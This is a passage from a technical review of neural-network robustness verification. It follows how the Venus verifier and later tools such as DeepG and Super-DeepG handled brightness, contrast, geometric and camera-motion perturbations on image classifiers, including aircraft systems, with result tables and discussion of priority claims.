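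A later version, Venus2, chose which ReLU to split on by counting how many others depended on it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested it on a fully connected digit network with six layers of 256 ReLUs in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021). At a radius of 0.05, Venus2 settled all 25 queries within the half-hour limit, while the older Venus settled 3. Venus2 came seventh of twelve tools in that year's international verification competition. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists it under only three of the eight scored benchmarks, and this limited its total score. None of the three contained a convolutional network, though other entrants were tackling ones with more than 14,000 ReLUs. Venus is not among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International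 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### Boeing's image classifier

In 2021, *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, returned to convolutional networks, this time much larger ones. It applied Venus to two systems that Boeing had developed for the Assured Autonomy programme. One is a classifier for obstacles that an aircraft approaches. Boeing trained it on ground vehicles and people, and wanted it to report anything else as a novel object, with aeroplanes as the test case. The classifier computes two scores and treats an object as novel if neither score reaches its threshold. The thresholds were a compromise that left a false-alarm rate of 20% and an overall error rate of 30%.

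Each input is a colour image of 255 by 255 pixels, or 195,075 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. The network has roughly 100,000 neurons. Venus ran out of memory or time before it could generate the constraints, so the team rewrote the encoding to exploit the structure of convolutions. A unit in the first layer, with its five-by-five kernel over three colours, depends on only 75 of the 195,075 inputs, so a program that stores a coefficient for every input uses nearly all its memory on zeros.

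The team then drew 20 correctly classified images at random and gave Venus two hours for each query, on a ten-core machine with 128 GB of memory:

| Radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided after 7,200 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 (average 2,500 s) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 (2,720 s) | 2 (4,850 s) | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 (4,200 s) | 10 |

These radii are L-infinity distances. Kouvaros and colleagues checked only norm-ball robustness, so their results do not show that the 2018 transformation method works at this size. In their conclusion, they cite the 2018 paper for an example of the richer properties that verification should move towards.

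The solver did well at the smallest radius, completing 20 proofs at about 42 minutes each for a network far larger than the digit classifier, but those proofs provide little evidence about the classifier. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the study does not specify, a camera that records 256 levels per colour has steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.0001 or even 0.001 is too small to reach the next level. None of the balls in the 26 proofs would then contain a second image that the camera could record, although the proofs would still cover tiny numerical errors from resizing an image in software. At 0.01, which is about two and a half steps, Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half the images. One of them made the network report a vehicle as a novel object.

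Kouvaros and colleagues point out that a complete verifier could in principle settle the undecided images if it had more time, but nobody knows how much more it would need.

Boeing's other system was far easier to verify. It uses eight numbers for the position, heading and speed of a landing aircraft and another vehicle to predict whether the two will collide. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units, and Venus answered every query about it in under a second.

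### Brightness and contrast on a larger network

In 2023 the Imperial group and Boeing returned to part of the 2018 property. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues examined a network that finds 16 points on a runway, which other software uses to calculate a landing aircraft's position and orientation. The network has 75 layers, about two million trainable parameters and 1.6 million non-linear elements, and it takes grey images of 112 by 112 pixels. The team had to overhaul Venus, which they say had supported only fully connected networks until then. This is odd given the earlier work on convolutional networks in 2018 and 2021, and it may mean that the code for those networks was never added to the main tool.

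They tested on 20 images whether all 16 points stay at the same pixels when an image changes in brightness or contrast or acquires noise, allowing three hours per query. Venus settled every brightness and contrast query. It proved 16 images robust to brightness offsets of up to 0.05 in either direction and found counterexamples for the other 4. For contrast changes of up to 5%, taking the published factors as departures from 1, it proved 18 images robust and found counterexamples for the other 2. For noise with a norm-ball radius of 0.001, a fiftieth of that brightness offset, Venus proved no images robust, found counterexamples for 8 and ran out of time on 12. The largest radius at which it proved any image robust to noise over the whole picture was 0.00000001.

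These figures support the 2018 argument for transformations better than the original experiment did. A brightness query has one unknown, which changes all 12,544 pixels together, while a noise query has one for every pixel. A norm ball containing the brightened images would have needed a radius of 0.05, and 8 of the 20 images already failed at 0.001. Kouvaros and colleagues obtained 16 proofs by treating brightness as a transformation, and a norm-ball query of radius 0.05 could not have given at least some of them. They did not test shifts or changes of scale.

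## How later researchers used and judged the paper

Other researchers studied shifts and changes of scale, mostly with methods that draw little on the 2018 encoding. The 2018 paper seems to have remained a preprint, posted online but never published by a journal or conference. Kouvaros and Lomuscio still cite it as a preprint in two later papers they co-wrote, Batten et al. (2024) and Durand et al. (2026).

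Tran, Bak and colleagues, who were outside Kouvaros and Lomuscio's group, cited the 2018 paper in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). They wrote that many tools could verify neural networks by then, but "only a handful of methods can deal with CNNs", and cited six works, including the 2018 paper. They added that only one of the six, a method that limits how many pixels may change, could handle networks as large as VGGNet, which classifies real photographs.

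Their own method describes a set of images as

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c and the v's are fixed images and linear constraints limit the coefficients. The brightness and contrast ranges of 2018 fit this form exactly. If c is black, v₁ is the original photograph and v₂ is white, then α₁ is the contrast factor and α₂ is the brightness offset. A convolutional layer turns such a set into another of the same kind, so the verifier only has to convolve each fixed image once. ReLUs and max-pooling are harder, because the set may split into a separate part for each linear piece.

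Tran and colleagues proved results for two versions of VGGNet, but only for tiny sets of inputs. They took photographs of bell peppers, along with copies that an attack had altered to fool the network, and checked stretches of the line between each photograph and its copy. The longest stretch was two ten-millionths of the line. They concluded that every method, including theirs, scales to large networks only when the set of inputs is small. The same limit applied to Venus on Boeing's classifier, where the smallest radius was the only one at which it settled every query.

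### Who was first

Kouvaros and Lomuscio had set aside VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, as a heuristic search, but later researchers recognised that it is exhaustive. Singh, Gehr and colleagues wrote in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) that it enumerates all possible rotations, though only for simple rotation algorithms. Later that year, Balunović, Baader and colleagues wrote in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that its discrete setting produces a finite number of images, which can be checked by brute force. A method with guarantees for shifts by whole pixels therefore existed a year before the 2018 paper.

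Neither of the 2019 papers cites Kouvaros and Lomuscio. The omission by Singh and colleagues means little, since their paper appeared only two months after the preprint. They claimed the first proof of robustness to rotations with interpolation, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not attempted. Using their verifier, DeepPoly, they showed that a fully connected network with 610 hidden units recognises one handwritten 3 when it is rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel changes by up to 0.001 before the rotation.

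To do this, they calculated a lowest and a highest value for every pixel and used DeepPoly to check the "box" of all images between the two. The proof failed when a single box covered the whole range of angles, because the box contained too many images that no rotation produces. It succeeded when they cut the range into 220 pieces of half a degree and calculated each box from 300 narrower slices. The proof took eight minutes in total. DeepPoly also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding errors cannot produce a false proof, a protection that the 2018 encoding lacks.

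The omission by Balunović and colleagues is harder to excuse, because they published a year after the preprint. They wrote that only DeepPoly's creators had proposed a way to certify robustness to geometric transformations, which overlooks Kouvaros and Lomuscio's work on shifts and scaling. On NeurIPS's review page for *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), the meta-reviewer called it "apparently the first paper" to verify non-trivial combinations of rotation, translation, scaling and shear. That description is fair if judged by results. The 2018 constraints allow a shift to follow a change of scale, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the two separately and had no rotation or shear. Their best remaining claim to being first is for varying contrast and brightness continuously in a complete verifier.

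Balunović and colleagues also provide some evidence about the 2018 translation results, in which Venus found only counterexamples. They trained a digit network in several ways and tried 100 random shifts of up to two pixels on each test image. After ordinary training, at least one shift changed the label for 52% of the images, and their verifier, DeepG, could certify 12%. After training on shifted digits and adversarial examples, at least one shift changed the label for only 1%, and DeepG certified 77%. Ordinary digit networks are fragile under small shifts, so many of the failures that Venus reported may have been genuine.

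### The authors' own criticism

The most direct criticism of the 2018 method came from Batten and colleagues, a team that included both Kouvaros and Lomuscio. They wrote that the paper used an L-infinity norm ball for geometric changes and that DeepPoly used intervals, "resulting in loose over-approximations". The norm ball is the paper's perturbation layer, which represents shifts by fractions of a pixel.

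This is too harsh as a verdict on the whole paper, since whole-pixel shifts and changes in contrast and brightness need no ball. But Batten and colleagues wanted to verify continuous rotation, shearing, scaling and translation, and for these the 2018 method offers nothing better than the ball.

A small example shows what the ball costs. Suppose that a row of three pixels has the values 0, 1 and 0, and that the row slides to the left by a distance t between 0 and 2. The first pixel becomes brighter as the white one arrives and darker as it leaves, so its value is

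G(t) = 1 − |t − 1|.

After a whole-pixel shift, the pixel's value is 0 or 1. Half-pixel shifts require a radius of 0.5, so the pixel may take any value from −0.5 to 1.5, regardless of the values of neighbouring pixels.

### Bounding each pixel by straight lines

Batten and colleagues keep the link between the pixel and the movement by writing each pixel's value as a function G(κ), where κ stands for the parameters of the transformation, such as an angle or a distance. They calculate G(κ) by finding the point in the original image from which the pixel comes, applying bilinear interpolation there, and then making any change in contrast and brightness. The resulting curve is usually too complicated for a linear program, so they enclose it between straight lines.

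DeepG already used one line below the curve and one above it. For the sliding row, this is no better than an interval. The curve reaches 1 in the middle, so any line above it must have an average height of at least 1, and the best line below it is 0. Two lines above the curve do much better. The lines t and 2 − t meet at the peak, and the lower of the two follows the curve exactly, which halves the enclosed area from 2 to 1. In general, the piecewise linear bounds have the form

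max(w₁κ + b₁, w₂κ + b₂) ≤ G(κ) ≤ min(w₃κ + b₃, w₄κ + b₄).

Because the same κ appears in the bounds for every pixel, the solver is much less free to give one pixel a value that fits a tiny movement of the image and its neighbour a value that fits a large one.

Balunović and colleagues compute the lines from samples. In one example, they follow a single pixel in an image of a digit as the digit rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians. At φ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A small linear program then finds the line that stays below all five points and is as close to them as possible on average, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.

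This line is not yet a valid bound, because the curve may dip below it between the samples. Checking every angle is impossible, but a Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the gap between line and curve can change with the angle. Within an interval of width h, the gap therefore differs from its value at the midpoint by at most Lh/2. The algorithm keeps halving intervals until it has found the largest violation to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the violation is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02. Lowering the line by their sum gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which lies below the curve at every angle in the range.

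Batten and colleagues apply the same procedure to each segment of their bounds. They divide the range of κ in two and fit a line to the samples in each half, but require both lines to bound the samples in the whole range. After the Lipschitz correction, they pass the bounds to Venus as linear constraints.

Their main experiment compares piecewise bounds with single lines. It uses 50 MNIST digits and allows Venus half an hour per query. On a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, the results were:

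| Transformation (published setting) | Proved robust, single lines | Proved robust, piecewise | Average time, single lines (s) | Average time, piecewise (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (10 degrees) | 20% | 48% | 1,447 | 1,044 |
| Shearing (0.2) | 18% | 50% | 1,548 | 1,044 |
| Scaling (1.3) | 0% | 10% | 1,750 | 1,663 |
| Translation (0.15) | 0% | 32% | 1,767 | 1,397 |

The piecewise program has more constraints but runs faster, because tighter bounds let the solver finish more proofs before the time limit. Even so, Venus left more than half of the rotation queries undecided. On a six-layer fully connected network, it proved at most one image robust to each of the four transformations. The experiment did not include the 2018 norm ball, so the claim that the ball is loose rests on its geometry and on the poor results of interval bounds, which also let each pixel vary independently. Balunović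 and colleagues could not certify any digits with interval bounds for shifts of up to two pixels.

Venus is complete only for the set between the lines, which still contains images that no rotation or shear produces. On one small fully connected network, for example, Venus reported counterexamples for 80% of the 50 sheared images with single lines and proved 26% robust with piecewise bounds. At least three images therefore have both a counterexample and a proof of robustness. Batten and colleagues describe the counterexamples as valid, but if the proofs are correct, the counterexamples for those three images cannot be real sheared digits.

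They also compared their results with DeepG's published figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under a combined rotation and shear. DeepG had certified 54.2% of the images. Venus certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with piecewise lines, so most of the improvement came from the MILP verifier, the part of the 2018 approach that the team had kept.

### A moving camera

Two years later, Durand and three colleagues extended the piecewise method from changes in a flat image to changes in the camera's position. They cite the 2018 paper once, as one of several works on affine transformations. Durand and his co-author Gariel work at Joby Aviation, an aircraft company.

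When a camera turns, the picture does not simply slide. With a focal length of 100 pixels, for example, turning the camera by 5 degrees displaces the centre of the image by about 8.7 pixels and a point 50 pixels to one side by about 11.4. If the object is flat, like a road sign or a runway, a homography describes the change exactly. It sends a point (u₀, v₀) to a point whose horizontal coordinate is

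u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃),

and the vertical coordinate has the same denominator. In an affine transformation, the denominator is always 1. Here it reflects the distance from the camera, which makes the far side of a sign look smaller than the near side.

The denominator is also a problem for the Lipschitz correction, because the formula is undefined where the denominator is zero. Durand and colleagues calculated that for a camera turning sideways this happens only at 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they tested. They then rewrote the algorithm that calculates the bounds. For rotations of up to 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, the average time per image fell by 89%, from 910 seconds to 99. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, it fell by 40%. These times cover only the calculation of the bounds, before Venus starts.

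They used the faster bounds to test networks from the international verification competition against six camera movements: three rotations of up to 5 degrees and three translations of up to a metre. Venus proved 25% of the MNIST digits and 7% of the CIFAR-10 images robust to a sideways turn. It proved no traffic sign robust to any movement, and 178 traffic-sign queries timed out. The team also checked a runway-visibility classifier for pilots. Venus certified 16% of the classifier's test images when the camera moved by 10 centimetres and 1% when it turned by 1 degree.

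These percentages are lower limits on robustness. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for a sideways turn of up to 1 degree to zero for a turn of up to 10 degrees. Wider turns are harder for the network, but they also bend the pixel curves more, so straight lines fit them less well. The figures do not separate these two effects. Nobody had trained the runway classifier to be robust. The results still matter to anyone who wants to certify such a system, because a camera on an aircraft will easily move by 10 centimetres, and Venus offered no guarantee for 84% of the images.

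### Many narrow ranges

Durand and colleagues chose Venus because they knew of no other tool that could use piecewise bounds in a complete MILP. They also acknowledged that another verifier, α-β-CROWN, had dominated the last few competitions. α-β-CROWN calculates fast, approximate bounds for the whole network and divides the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose to settle it. Since 2018, the approach behind Venus has instead been to start from an exact program and look for ways to solve it with less computation.

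Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), a team from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, applied fast approximate bounds to geometric changes. Their paper, *Certified geometric robustness*, presented Super-DeepG, a version of DeepG for graphics processors. They did not cite the 2018 paper. They wrote that the MILP solver in the method of Batten and colleagues struggles to scale to large networks.

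Super-DeepG replaces two slow steps in DeepG. DeepG ran a linear program for every pixel to fit a line below the samples. Cohen and colleagues observed that the best line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it would bring it closer to all of them. For a transformation with one parameter, they therefore take each sample as the point of contact, calculate the best slope directly, and keep the best line. For the Lipschitz correction, they replace the repeated halving with a fixed grid fine enough to guarantee the same tolerance. A graphics processor can then process all pixels at once.

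On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40, so Super-DeepG was 526 times faster. Both certified 98 of 100 images, which were all the images the network classifies correctly without rotation. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, but Super-DeepG was still 315 times faster on CIFAR-10.

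Batten and colleagues had argued for one wide range of angles with tight bounds, because every extra piece requires new bounds and another run of a slow verifier. When their method and Super-DeepG both divided the 60 degrees into ten pieces, their piecewise bounds were more precise and certified 91 images, against 86 for Super-DeepG. But Super-DeepG took 1.14 seconds per image instead of 28.3. With 60 pieces and coarser sampling, it certified all 98 images in 0.40 seconds each. When each run is fast, many narrow ranges do better than a few wide ones with an exact solver.

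Cohen and colleagues could not run the 2024 code because it depends on a MILP verifier, so they used the published times. Their remark about scaling is therefore not based on their own measurements, though the traffic-sign queries that ran out of time are consistent with it. They did test Super-DeepG on a larger network for TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. For rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, it certified 18 of 100 images in under four seconds each, while the network classified 59 correctly without rotation. Super-DeepG divided the ten-degree range into 500 pieces. This resembles the enumeration of Pei and colleagues, except that the linear bounds also cover every angle in between.
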